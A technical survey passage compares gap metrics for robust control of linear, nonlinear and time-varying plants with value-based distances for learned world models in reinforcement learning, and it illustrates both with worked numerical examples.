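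Model order also affects the L-gap. For a plant with one input, the set of trajectories of length L has dimension L + n, where n is the order of the plant, and noise makes this dimension hard to determine. Padoan and Coulson (2025), in *Distances between finite-horizon linear behaviors*, point out that the L-gap takes its maximum value of 1, or is undefined, when the dimensions differ. Adding a lag of a microsecond to a slow plant would raise its order by one and put it at distance 1 from the original, although the two would be indistinguishable under any practical controller. Padoan and Coulson propose distances that can compare sets of different dimensions, and demonstrate them on anomaly detection, not on feedback control.

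### One controller for many plants

Comparing the 9F with the 6F is a small case of the general problem of dividing a collection of plants into groups that can share a controller. Munser, Hempel and colleagues (2020), in *Prototypical Description and Controller Design for a Set of Systems*, do this for 80 linear systems, some of them unstable, with known transfer functions. They compute the ν-gap between every pair and group the systems so that no two members of a group are more than 0.6 apart, which gives five groups. Members of the same group often have very different open-loop step responses, as P1 and P3 do.

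Each group needs a model for designing its controller. Munser and colleagues start with the member whose largest distance to any other member is smallest. They find the frequency at which the farthest member differs most from this model, move the model's response there to the value that best suits the whole group, and repeat until the largest distance stops shrinking. In the first group, this reduces the largest distance from 0.51 to 0.31. The controller they design for the resulting model has a margin of 0.40, which exceeds 0.31, so it is guaranteed to stabilize every member. The same margin on the starting model would not have guaranteed this, because the largest distance was 0.51.

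Five controllers stabilize all 80 systems, but plants far from their group's model respond differently from it. This is expected, because the simple bound leaves the farthest member of the first group a margin of only 0.09. Five controllers may be more than necessary. Munser and colleagues state that two systems share a stabilizing controller only if their ν-gap is below the best achievable margin, but a gain of 0.2 stabilizes both P1 and P2, which are 0.89 apart.

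Grouping unknown plants in this way would require measuring them. The turbine procedure tailors its input to one pair of plants, so it would be very slow for 80 plants, which form 3,160 pairs. Measuring each plant's frequency response once would give all the chordal distances from 80 experiments, but less precisely at each pair's worst frequency.

Zhang, Papachristodoulou and Kempf (2026), in *Data-Based Clustering and Control of Similar Biological Systems*, group plants from recordings instead. They apply this to controlling gene expression in bacteria, where an experiment may involve up to a million cells, and simulate 100 cells with reaction rates up to 20 percent above or below the nominal values. They use a version of the L-gap that includes only trajectories starting from rest. The dimension of this set of trajectories doesn't depend on the plant's order, so the problem with unequal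 dimensions doesn't arise. They then design one controller for each group's leader and use it for every plant in the group.

Their theorem guarantees that the shared loop is *well-posed*, meaning that the external signals determine every signal in it over the chosen L samples. This is much weaker than stability. In their sampled model, the output reacts to the input only after a delay, so any linear controller that uses only past and present measurements gives a well-posed loop, however different the plants are. The more useful result bounds how far a member's response can depart from the leader's. If the distance between them is 0.1 and the leader's loop has a margin of 0.87 over the same L samples, the two responses differ by at most 0.18 times the size of the external signals. The bound applies only to those L samples, and the difference may grow without limit afterwards.

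## Gap metrics for nonlinear and time-varying plants

The chordal distance and the winding-number condition both require a frequency response, which many plants don't have. In a nonlinear plant, such as a valve that can't open past its limit, the gain depends on the size of the signal. A linear plant whose coefficients change over time, such as an aircraft that burns fuel, can turn a sinusoid at one frequency into a mixture of several. Both kinds of plant still have a graph, the set of input-output pairs they allow, and one can compare graphs without a frequency response.

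### Maps between graphs

Georgiou and Smith outlined a theory built on this idea in *Robustness analysis of nonlinear feedback systems* (1996) and published it in full the following year. They look for a map that takes every pair in one plant's graph to a pair in the other's while changing each pair as little as possible. P1 and P3 need inputs that differ by only 0.02y to produce the same output y, so one such map takes (u, y) in P1's graph to (u − 0.02y, y) in P3's.

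In general, let x = (u, y) be a pair in the graph of the model G, and let Φ be a map from this graph to the graph of the plant G′. The map must be causal, so Φ(x) at any moment may depend only on x up to that moment. The *nonlinear gap* from G to G′ is

δ(G,G′) = inf over Φ of sup over x of ‖Φ(x) − x‖ / ‖x‖.

The gap from one plant to another is defined using maps that take the first plant's input-output pairs to the second's. It is the largest relative change that the best such map makes to any pair, measured from the start up to any chosen time. For linear time-invariant plants and finite-energy signals, it equals the older gap metric whenever the older metric is below 1.

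The matching margin comes from the closed loop, which receives an input disturbance d and a reference r. The loop splits the pair w = (d, r) into a pair x that the plant allows and a pair that the controller allows. If γ is the largest ratio ‖x‖/‖w‖, the margin is 1/γ. Doyle, Georgiou and Smith had studied this splitting for nonlinear loops in *The parallel projection operators of a nonlinear feedback system*.

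French and Bian, in *A biased approach to nonlinear robust stability and performance*, restate the main theorem. If γ is finite and δ(G,G′) is below 1/γ, the same controller also gives a finite ratio on G′, and that ratio is at most

γ(1 + δ)/(1 − δγ).

The model's loop splits any external signal w into x and a controller pair c. The real plant can produce Φ(x), so the real loop responds to the external signal Φ(x) + c with Φ(x). This signal differs from w by at most δ‖x‖, which is at most δγ‖w‖. Its size is therefore at least (1 − δγ)‖w‖, while the response is at most (1 + δ)γ‖w‖. Dividing the second by the first gives the bound. The harder part is to show that every external signal can be written as Φ(x) + c for some w. French and Bian do this with a fixed-point theorem, assuming only that the real loop is causal and has at most one response to each signal.

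The argument also holds when the size of a signal is its peak, the larger of the greatest values that |u| and |y| reach, instead of its energy. With C = 1, P1 has a margin of 0.707 for energy but only 0.251 for peaks, because γ is 3.98 for peaks. The map from P1 to P3 changes a pair by at most two percent in either measure. The theorem therefore limits the peak ratio for P3 to 4.41, and the true value is 4.02. Unlike the linear ν-gap theorem, this version directly limits the peaks of the plant's input and output.

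### Saturation makes the signal range part of the distance

Suppose the actuator of P1 can deliver only inputs between −1 and 1. The plant becomes

y′ + y = 100·sat(u),

where sat(u) equals u inside the limits and the nearest limit outside them. As long as |u| stays at or below 1, the plant with saturation and the plant without it allow exactly the same pairs, and no experiment that stays in this range can tell them apart. With a constant input U above 1, the linear plant's output settles at 100U and the saturated plant's at 100, so the difference grows without bound as U increases.

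The gap between the linear and saturated plants depends on R, the largest peak that signals may have. It is zero for R up to 1. For larger R, holding the input at R for about 0.01 seconds brings the linear plant's output to R. The saturated plant's output can reach only 1 in that time, so each of its input-output pairs differs from the linear plant's pair by at least R − 1. Dividing by the peak R gives a gap of at least 1 − 1/R. The gap exceeds the margin of 0.251 at R = 1.34 and approaches 1 as R grows.

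Georgiou and Smith's theory has a version for bounded signals. Suppose the model's loop has ratio γ for external signals up to size D, and δ is the gap over model pairs up to size γD. If δγ is less than 1, the real loop has a finite ratio for all external signals smaller than (1 − δγ)D. Setting D = 0.251 here keeps the model's signals within ±1 and makes the gap zero. A larger D doesn't help, because δ then grows so fast that (1 − δγ)D shrinks.

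The table compares this guarantee with the actual behavior of P1 and P3 with C = 1, calculated directly. The size of the external signals is the larger of the peaks of d and r.

| Plant with input limited to ±1 | Size guaranteed from the linear model | Size at which the loop can fail |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.251 | none |
| P3 | 0.249 | just above 49.5 |

The saturated P1 loop is stable for signals of any size and keeps the linear loop's peak ratio of 3.98. P3, however, is unstable without control, and once its output passes 100, even the strongest opposing input cannot bring it back. With no input disturbance, a constant reference of 98 takes the output to 98.99, but a reference of 100 makes it diverge. No controller can remove this limit, because a large enough disturbance can hold the actuator at its upper limit for 0.7 seconds, and by then the output has passed 100. So any guarantee for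 the saturated P3 must be limited to a stated signal range, whatever the distance.

The guarantee covers only about a two-hundredth of P3's real range, mostly because the gap allows for many kinds of error besides saturation. Modelling saturation alone guarantees a much larger range. Saturation acts like a gain that varies between 1/R and 1 when |u| reaches R, which is a relative error of at most 1 − 1/R. Griggs, Lanzon and Anderson, in *On Vinnicombe Metrics and the Stability Robustness of Linear Time-varying Systems*, use the fact that a linear loop tolerates all time-varying relative errors up to a given size if and only if it tolerates all time-invariant ones of that size. P1's loop tolerates a relative error of 1.01, so saturation cannot destabilize it. P3's loop tolerates an error of 0.99, which allows the commanded input to reach almost 100 times the actuator's limit.

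### Responses that don't shrink with the disturbance

Some useful loops have no finite ratio γ, even for small signals. French and Bian give an example from adaptive control, in which the controller adjusts its own gain while it runs. The plant is y′ = θy + u with an unknown positive θ. The controller applies −k times the measured output and raises k at a rate α times the square of that measurement. Since k starts at 0, any disturbance that moves the output makes it grow at least until k reaches θ. By then the integral of the squared measurement is θ/α, however small the disturbance was. The ratio of response to disturbance is therefore unbounded and the margin 1/γ is zero, yet the loop settles and tolerates small changes to the plant.

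French and Bian therefore allow a fixed offset β in the definition of stability,

‖x‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ + β,

and prove that the loop keeps this property if δγ is less than 1. For a linear loop without an offset, a larger margin 1/γ always means a smaller worst-case response. With an offset this no longer holds, because the guaranteed margin depends only on γ but the response depends on both numbers. Suppose one design has γ = 2 and β = 5 and another has γ = 3 and β = 0.1. The first has the better guaranteed margin, 0.5 against 0.33, but for a disturbance of size 1 its response may reach 7, compared with 3.1 for the second. In the adaptive example, raising α lowers the bound on the offset because k reaches a stabilizing value sooner, but raises the bound on γ because k then overshoots. French and Bian conclude that a designer has to specify requirements for robustness and for nominal performance separately.

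The distance can also include an offset, so that it ignores any change of bounded size. In *Generalized Gap Metrics and Robust Stability of Nonlinear Systems*, Bian adds a delay of h seconds to the saturated integrator y′ = sat(u) under a feedback gain of 1. Without an offset, the gap is at most h and the peak ratio is 4, so the theorem guarantees stability for delays below 0.25 seconds. The loop tolerates 1.57 seconds by the standard small-signal calculation. The output cannot move faster than 1 per second, so the delay never changes it by more than h. If the distance treats this change as an offset, the gap is zero and the loop is stable with bias for every delay.

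This second guarantee is much weaker than it sounds. With a delay of 2 seconds, a tiny disturbance grows into an oscillation that does not die out, although its amplitude stays below about 2. Bian also finds that, under mild conditions, adding a bounded nonlinear term to a linear plant gives a plant at distance zero from the original. We can therefore use a distance that ignores offsets to show that signals stay bounded, but not that a pressure stays below its limit.

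### Replacing the winding number

The nonlinear gap extends the older gap metric. Extending the ν-gap, which certifies more plants, requires a substitute for the winding-number condition. *The Vinnicombe metric for nonlinear operators* (Anderson, Brinsmead and De Bruyne, 2002) provides a substitute for linear time-varying plants. Each plant's normalized factors N and M, which were numbers at each frequency, become operators on whole signals. The size of a combination of the two plants' factors replaces the largest chordal distance.

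For the count of unstable zeros, Anderson and colleagues use *Lyapunov exponents*, the long-run exponential growth rates of a linear system's solutions. For a system with constant coefficients, these are the real parts of its poles. They build two auxiliary systems from the pair of plants. If the two systems have the same number of positive exponents, and one of them has no exponent equal to zero, the ν-gap is the size of the combined operator. Otherwise it is 1. They also extend the distance to nonlinear plants, but only as a pseudometric, so two different plants can be at distance zero.

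In *Time-varying generalisations of the gap and ν-gap metrics induce the same topology*, Khong and Cantoni use a version of the ν-gap that replaces the count with a *Fredholm index*. The index of a linear map is the number of independent inputs it sends to zero minus the number of independent output directions it does not reach. Here the map projects one plant's graph onto the other's, and its index must be zero for every starting time.

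The index is nonzero for the low-gain pair 0.01/(s + 1) and 0.01/(s − 1) because the stable plant's graph contains every finite-energy input, while the unstable plant's graph is missing one direction. The two graphs are otherwise almost the same, since the outputs are tiny compared with the inputs. For P1 and P3, the outputs dominate and both graphs contain essentially the same outputs, so no direction is missing.

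Khong and Cantoni also bound how far the two metrics can differ. The gap is at least the ν-gap and at most the ν-gap divided by the best margin achievable on the first plant. For P1 that margin is 0.711, so the gap from P1 to another plant is at most 1.41 times the ν-gap.

Neither substitute applies directly to a nonlinear plant, because the exponents and the index are defined for linear systems. *Homotopy for the ν-gap* (2001) describes the winding-number condition in a way that doesn't depend on linearity. For plants with several inputs or outputs, the condition holds exactly when the two plants are connected by a *homotopy*, a continuous path of plants, along which the largest chordal distance from the starting plant stays below 1.

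The equivalence needs a qualification for plants with one input and one output. Brinsmead and Anderson (2002), in *Properties of the Graph Topology for Scalar Transfer Functions*, discuss the pair ε/(s − 1) and −ε/(s − 1). With ε = 0.1, the pair passes the winding-number test and its ν-gap is 0.198. Yet every path between the two through such plants contains a plant at distance 1 from the starting plant. The simplest path, for example, lowers the gain from 0.1 through zero to −0.1. At zero gain, the input no longer affects the output and the transfer function has no unstable pole.

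Adding a second output removes the obstacle. If the two outputs have transfer functions ε·cos φ/(s − 1) and ε·sin φ/(s − 1), turning φ from 0 to 180 degrees reverses the sign of the first without the plant's gain reaching zero. A path-based definition of a nonlinear ν-gap must therefore specify which plants a path may pass through, and a stricter rule sets the distance to 1 for more pairs of plants.

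Definitions of the gap that agree for linear plants can differ for nonlinear ones. James, Smith and Vinnicombe study several versions of the nonlinear gap and ν-gap in *GAP metrics, representations, and nonlinear robust stability*, and introduce conditions that relate them and their stability margins. Readers can therefore compare a reported nonlinear gap with a margin only if they know the gap's definition, signal norm and signal range.

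### What engineers can compute

For linear time-invariant plants, the ν-gap can be computed by scanning over frequency and counting zeros. Zahedzadeh, Marquez and Chen, in *On the Computation of an Upper Bound on the Gap Metric*, wrote in 2008 that no generally applicable method existed for the nonlinear gap, and that the few worked examples depended heavily on the system. Under the definition, any map between the graphs gives an upper bound, as the map from P1 to P3 does. One input-output pair of one plant gives a lower bound if it lies far from every pair the other plant allows, as in the saturation example. A guarantee needs the upper bound, and a good map usually comes from knowing how the two plants differ.

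Zahedzadeh and colleagues propose a bound that doesn't require such knowledge. For stable plants, the gap is at most the sum of their gains. This bound is easy to apply but loose. The distance from a plant to itself is zero, but the bound is twice the plant's gain. For two plants with a gain of 100, the bound is 200, although no margin exceeds 1. Their companion bound on the loop's ratio γ requires the product of the plant's and controller's gains to be below 1, which excludes P1 with C = 1.

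Small time-varying errors are easier to handle. Griggs and colleagues consider the plant y′ = −y + u, measured by a sensor whose gain varies as 1 + ε·sin t. Even for this simple example, they know of no formula for the exact ν-gap, because the factors depend on a differential equation they could not solve analytically. The general bound of Anderson and colleagues gives 0.707ε. A finer calculation gives 0.540ε, but this bounds only a first-order approximation of the gap, which holds for small ε. For comparison, a constant gain error of ε gives a ν-gap of about 0.5ε, so both bounds are useful here.

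Griggs and colleagues hope to handle nonlinear plants in the same way, by linearizing them along their trajectories, which produces linear time-varying plants. The engineer usually doesn't know the trajectories in advance and so has to cover a whole class of them. Georgiou's *Differential stability and robust control of nonlinear systems* also bases a distance on linearizations along trajectories. For the saturated P3, a trajectory that keeps the input beyond its limit linearizes to y′ = y with no input, which no controller can stabilize. The engineer therefore has to exclude such trajectories from the class, which again means choosing a signal range.

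The margin can be as hard to find as the distance, because γ is the largest ratio over all external signals in the range. Graphical tools may help find the margin. *Scaled Relative Graph Analysis of General Interconnections of SISO Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes an exact method for nonlinear loops, similar to classical frequency-response plots, that can bound a loop's gain but does not measure the distance between two plants.

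A neural-network model raises the same difficulties. One can bound the network's gain from its weights, but the sum-of-gains bound does not shrink as the network approaches the plant. A tighter bound needs a map between the network's trajectories and the plant's, over a range that the training data may not cover. Work from 2025 and 2026 has not yet been searched for such computations on neural-network models or controllers, so some may exist.

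## Value-based distances for learned models in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, one can compare two models by computing the reward the same policy earns on each, without using frequency responses or maps between graphs. The resulting measures bound the error in predicted reward. Some also serve as training losses, so the model is fitted to the features of the environment that affect the policy's reward.

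### Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* describes a system by its states s, the actions a, the probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to each next state s′, and a reward for each step. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π chooses the actions. Its *value function* V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 69 steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one. If rewards lie between 0 and R, values lie between 0 and R/(1 − γ), which is 100R at γ = 0.99.

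The value function satisfies the *Bellman equation*, which says that the value of a state is the expected reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. A learned world model replaces P with an estimate P̂. Engineers usually fit P̂ by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that gives the recorded transitions the highest probability. With plenty of data, this minimizes the average *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, the expected value of log(P/P̂) under the real system. We assume below that the reward function is known.

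### The simulation lemma

Let V be the value function of a policy on the real system and V̂ its value function on the model. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ·(E_P[V̂(s′)] − E_P̂[V̂(s′)]) + γ·E_P[V(s′) − V̂(s′)],

where E_P and E_P̂ are averages over the next state on the real system and on the model. The first term is the error from one step, and the second passes on the errors from later steps. If the one-step difference in expected value never exceeds e, adding up the discounted errors gives

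|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γe/(1 − γ).

The *simulation lemma* bounds e using only the probabilities. Suppose that the L1 distance, the sum of |P − P̂| over all next states, is at most ε for every state and action. The model then puts at most ε/2 of the probability on the wrong states, and each misplaced unit changes the expected value by at most R/(1 − γ). Therefore

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γεR / (2(1 − γ)²).

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, credit the lemma to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 49.5, about half the largest possible value of 100. The bound is therefore very weak even for a model that misplaces only half a percent of the probability at each step.

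Actual errors can come close to the bound. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down permanently, which happens with probability 0.005 per step, and the discount factor is 0.99. A model that leaves out breakdowns has an L1 error of 0.01. Under the model, a running machine has a value of 100, but its true value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995), or 66.9. The error of 33.1 is two thirds of the bound. If the breakdown probability is 0.0005 instead, the error is 4.7 and the bound is 4.95.

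Using the model to choose a policy can double the loss, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one. In the numerical example, the guaranteed bound on the loss is then 99 out of 100. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this growth with the square of the horizon a major issue and attributes it mainly to fitting an unconstrained model with a prediction loss. One remedy is to limit how fast the model can magnify a small error.

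### Counting how far a prediction misses

The L1 distance doesn't depend on how far apart two states are. Asadi and colleagues illustrate this with a system that changes its state by +c₁ or −c₁ at random, and a model that uses c₂ instead. If c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 1.01, the system and the model share no possible next states from a given state, so the L1 distance is 2, its maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite. The *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, is only 0.01.

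To bound errors over many steps, Asadi and colleagues also need a *Lipschitz constant* K, the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states. If the one-step Wasserstein error is at most Δ, the error after n steps is at most

Δ(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹),

where K is the smaller of the constants for the model and the real system. This reproduces the closed-loop behaviour of P1 and P3 with C = 1. With a reference of 1 and an output updated every 0.005 seconds, simple time-stepping gives y′ = 0.495y + 0.5 for P1 and y′ = 0.505y + 0.5 for P3, where y′ is now the next output. The one-step error never exceeds 0.0101 when both start at zero. The bound approaches 0.0101/(1 − 0.495) = 0.02, exactly the difference between their final outputs of 0.99 and 1.01. The L1 distance would be 2 at almost every step, because the predictions are never quite equal.

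For a fixed policy and a reward that changes by at most L per unit of distance, the value error is at most

γLΔ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)),

as long as γK is below 1. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and Δ = 0.01, this is 99 for K = 1 but 9.1 for K = 0.9 and 2.0 for K = 0.5. Feedback that draws neighbouring trajectories together therefore makes a model error much less costly. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar bound for deterministic models, with an extra factor that grows with how sharply the policy's actions change from one state to the next.

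Like the ν-gap, this distance depends on units. An engineer has to decide how many degrees of tilt count as much as a metre of position, and a poor choice can hide an important error.

### Penalizing only the errors that change the value

Suppose a delivery robot stops at dock A, at dock B one metre further on, or at ramp C ten metres beyond B. Each dock has a value of 10 and the ramp has a value of 0. The true probabilities of stopping at A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the expected value is 8. The table compares two models.

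| | Probabilities of A, B, C | KL divergence | Error in expected value | Wasserstein distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.161 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Model 2 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.041 | 1 | 1.0 |

Maximum likelihood selects model 2, even though model 1 gives the ramp the correct probability and only confuses the two docks, which doesn't matter for this value function. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same point about any two next states of equal value, which a model can swap without penalty under a value-aware loss but not under likelihood training.

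Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a training objective. For each state and action, their loss is

sup over V in F of |E_P[V(s′)] − E_P̂[V(s′)]|²,

averaged over the states and actions in the data. F is a class of functions that the planner might use as value functions. Taking the worst function in F avoids having to know the right one in advance. The choice of F determines how selective the loss is. Farahmand, in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, gives the extreme case in which F contains only constant functions. Every model then has zero loss, however wrong its probabilities.

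The other extreme is the class of all functions whose slope is at most c. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* by Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018) proves that the loss for this class is exactly (cW)², where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two next-state distributions. The proof uses the fact that W is also the largest difference in expected value over all functions of slope at most 1. In the robot example, the value falls by 1 per metre between B and C, and model 2's Wasserstein distance equals its value error. Model 1's distance is 0.2 because some other function of slope 1 does distinguish the docks.

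Using the larger class makes the loss less selective. By this identity, if the system and the model are both deterministic, the value-aware loss becomes ordinary squared prediction error, because the Wasserstein distance is then the distance between the predicted and actual next states. Any advantage over squared prediction error must come from a smaller class F. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that the Wasserstein expression is only an upper bound for such a class.

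The value function must also have a bounded slope. Asadi, Cater and colleagues prove that the slope is at most L/(1 − γK) when γK is below 1. The slope may be unbounded where a small difference determines whether the system recovers or collapses. For P3 with a limited actuator, the controller can bring back an output just below 100 but not one just above it, so the value can change abruptly there.

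Farahmand's iterative version replaces the worst function in F with the one the planner is currently using. *Value iteration* computes each value estimate from the previous one, using only the previous estimate's expected value at the next state. In each round, the algorithm fits the model to predict that quantity, then updates the estimate. For a fixed value function, the squared error is at most that of the best model in the chosen class plus a term that falls as n^(−1/(1+α)), where n is the number of samples and α, between 0 and 1, is larger for richer classes. However, the resulting model is suited to one step of planning and may be poor for the next value estimate. The same difficulty arose in Schrama's rounds of identification and control design.

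### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ask which models a planner could use interchangeably. Let T_π v be the result of one *Bellman update* of a function v under policy π: the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of v at the next state. A model is *value equivalent* to the real system for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if its updates agree with the true ones,

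T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱,

where T̃_π is the update computed on the model.

In the robot example, suppose 𝒱 contains only the function with values 10, 10 and 0 at A, B and C. Every model that gives C a probability of 0.2 is then equivalent to the true model, however it divides the remaining 0.8 between A and B. If 𝒱 also contains a function that is 1 at B and 0 elsewhere, an equivalent model must also give B a probability of 0.3, so only the true model is left.

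Grimm and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and with enough of both, the set contains no model other than the true one. For a system with |S| states and |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most |S|(|S||A| − mk) free numbers in the transition probabilities. A system with 10 states and 4 actions starts with 360 free numbers. With four policies, one for each action, that always take that action, five functions leave at most 200 free numbers and ten leave none. Nine functions can already be enough, because the probabilities must add up to one.

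The model may only have to agree with the real system on far fewer functions. If the planner represents every value function as a weighted sum of d fixed features, agreement on those d features is enough. Grimm and colleagues also show that the planner reaches the same solution with the model as with the real system if every Bellman update of a function in 𝒱 stays in 𝒱 and Π covers all the actions.

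To evaluate one policy, the model only has to predict accurately the expected next-state value of that policy's true value function V. If this prediction is wrong by at most e, the policy's value computed on the model is wrong by at most γe/(1 − γ). For the machine that breaks down, e is 0.005 × 66.9 = 0.334 and the bound is 33.1, which is the exact error. But V is unknown before the model exists, much as the final controller is unknown when an engineer chooses a model for control design.

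Maximum likelihood can fail to select an equivalent model. If the only choices were models 1 and 2 above, it would select model 2, although model 1 is equivalent for the robot's value function. A richer model class that contained the true probabilities would remove this conflict, given enough data.

### Comparison with the ν-gap

| Measure | What it covers | True metric? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
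| ν-gap | all controllers with a margin above β | yes | stability and a minimum margin |
| Largest L1 distance | all policies and all rewards between 0 and R | yes | limited value error |
| Largest Wasserstein distance | rewards of bounded slope and policies with γK below 1 | yes | limited value error |
| Value-aware loss | functions in F, at recorded states and actions | no | accurate Bellman updates on average over the data |
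| Value equivalence | policies in Π and functions in 𝒱 | no, it is a yes-or-no relation | identical Bellman updates |

A metric is zero only for identical models and satisfies the triangle inequality. The value-aware loss can be zero for different models, such as the true model and model 1. Squaring also breaks the triangle inequality, though taking the square root restores it. A distance of zero between different models can be an advantage when choosing a simple model, because it shows which details can be left out. It becomes a weakness when someone reuses the model for a purpose that 𝒱 does not represent.

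Unlike the ν-gap theorem, the L1 bound needs no margin, because bounded rewards and discounting limit how much any policy can lose. For the same reason, the bound is very weak over long horizons. In the Wasserstein bound, 1 − γK plays a role similar to the margin, since a policy that damps disturbances tolerates a larger model error.

None of the value-based measures guarantees stability, because the error in discounted value can be small even when the loop is unstable. For example, suppose the state follows x′ = 1.004x and each step costs x². At γ = 0.99, the total discounted cost is finite because 0.99 × 1.004² is slightly below 1, yet x grows without limit.

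When a ν-gap is too large, some controller with an adequate margin fails, but a model can violate value equivalence without making the policy worse. For example, a model that overestimates every value by the same amount gives wrong Bellman updates, but it still ranks the actions correctly and leads to the same policy, so the application cost of its error would be zero.

### Do models trained this way lead to better policies?

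Lambert and colleagues (2020) studied *objective mismatch*, the difference between the prediction objective used to train a model and the reward its user wants. According to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they found that one-step likelihood often doesn't correlate with control performance. Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue that research on generative world models has repeated the problem by relying on measures of video quality, and that a model's fidelity is well defined only relative to a set of policies and value functions. The frequent lack of correlation is a good reason to distrust likelihood as a score, but it doesn't show that training on a value-based loss works better.

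Grimm and colleagues tested that on three small tasks: moving between four rooms, catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. They collected data with random actions, fitted models of limited capacity, and compared the policies obtained from value-equivalent and maximum-likelihood models over 30 runs. When 𝒱 consisted of the true value functions of random policies, the value-equivalent models led to better policies in every setting, especially when model capacity was very restricted. An engineer wouldn't have those value functions, but value equivalence still did better in most comparisons when 𝒱 contained only functions that the planner could represent, such as randomly generated neural networks. These results support the theory's prediction that the method helps when the model is too simple to represent the system, but they don't show what happens with a large model.

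Results with deep networks were less encouraging. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Voelcker and colleagues, starts from the observation that earlier value-aware losses had not improved performance, despite the theory behind them. One possible reason is that a wrong prediction can still have the right value. If the estimated value is x², the loss does not penalize a model for predicting −3 instead of 3. A prediction far from the data may also have a matching value only because the value estimate is wrong there.

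Their alternative keeps the squared prediction error but rescales it by the gradient of the current value function. If the value changes by 10 per metre and doesn't depend on the colour of the walls, an error of 0.1 metres counts as 1 and an error in colour counts as 0. The loss still penalises deviations from the observed next state in every direction that affects the value. But the gradient only describes how small errors change the value. It is zero at a peak of the value function, so the loss gives no weight to an error there, even if a larger one would greatly reduce the value.

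### Calibration with stochastic models

Value-aware losses have a further problem when they use random samples. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of losses that includes the one used by MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model. If the algorithm draws one next state from the model, takes one from the data, and squares the difference between their values, the result on average is the squared error in expected value, plus the variance of the value under the model, plus a constant. Minimizing this loss therefore favours models with too little randomness.

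For the delivery robot, let q be the model's probability of ending on the ramp. The true value of q is 0.2. Apart from the constant, the average loss is

(2 − 10q)² + 100q(1 − q) = 4 + 60q,

which is smallest at q = 0. With unlimited data, training would settle on a model in which the robot never reaches the ramp, and the expected value would be 10 instead of 8. Averaging k samples from the model divides the variance term by k. The best q is still 0 for two samples, rises to 0.1 for four, and reaches only 0.167 for ten.

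Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by estimating the variance from several model samples and subtracting it, though their printed formula subtracts the right amount only for two samples and too much for more. The correction removes the bias in the model, but MuZero's loss also trains the value function, which remains biased. When the loss compares independent samples, it pulls together the values of all states that can follow the same state. Even with a perfect model, the values of the robot's docks and ramp would all tend towards 8. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and training the value function separately on observed or simulated transitions.

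A deterministic model avoids the variance term. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity conditions, some deterministic model gives the correct expected next-state value even when the real system is random. For the robot, such a model could predict a stop 3 metres from dock A, where the robot never stops. If the value falls evenly from B to C, it is 8 at that point. The prediction gives the correct average reward but would be useless for deciding whether the robot can reach a forbidden ramp.

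On 1,000 small random problems with models of limited capacity, the corrected loss gave lower value error than the alternatives, including maximum-likelihood training, except when the system was nearly deterministic. In seven simulated tasks with a humanoid and a dog, the correction clearly helped the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid but mattered less on the dog. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog, even though the simulator is deterministic. The best results on the humanoid came from a deterministic model trained with a value-aware loss while a separate method learned the value function.

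### The case for likelihood

On the humanoid tasks, the value-aware loss gave only trivial performance unless it was combined with a second loss that trained the model to predict its own representation of the next state. For stochastic models, this second loss is a likelihood, so the experiments support combining value-aware and likelihood training more than replacing one with the other. A prediction loss lets the model learn while the value estimate is still poor.

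The two goals can conflict when combined. A deterministic model trained on squared prediction error learns the average next state. For the robot, that average is 2.5 metres, where the value is 8.5 instead of 8. The two goals agree in general only if the value is a linear function of the representation plus a constant.

Critics of likelihood sometimes understate its theoretical support. Farahmand notes that a model with a small KL divergence also gives accurate Bellman updates for every bounded value function, because Pinsker's inequality limits the L1 distance to at most √(2·KL). The guarantee can be very loose. In the earlier example, reducing the simulation-lemma bound from 49.5 to 1 would require a KL divergence below about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at every state and action. But a value-aware loss can cover every bounded value function only by using a large class of functions, which makes it much less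 selective about the model errors it penalizes.

Maximizing likelihood also gives calibrated probabilities in stochastic models. With enough data and a model class that contains the true probabilities, it finds q = 0.2 for the robot's ramp, where the uncorrected sampled loss gives 0. In that situation there is little reason to replace a standard method with one that depends on a changing value estimate. Value-aware training is most useful when the model can't represent everything about the environment and the engineer knows how the model will be used.

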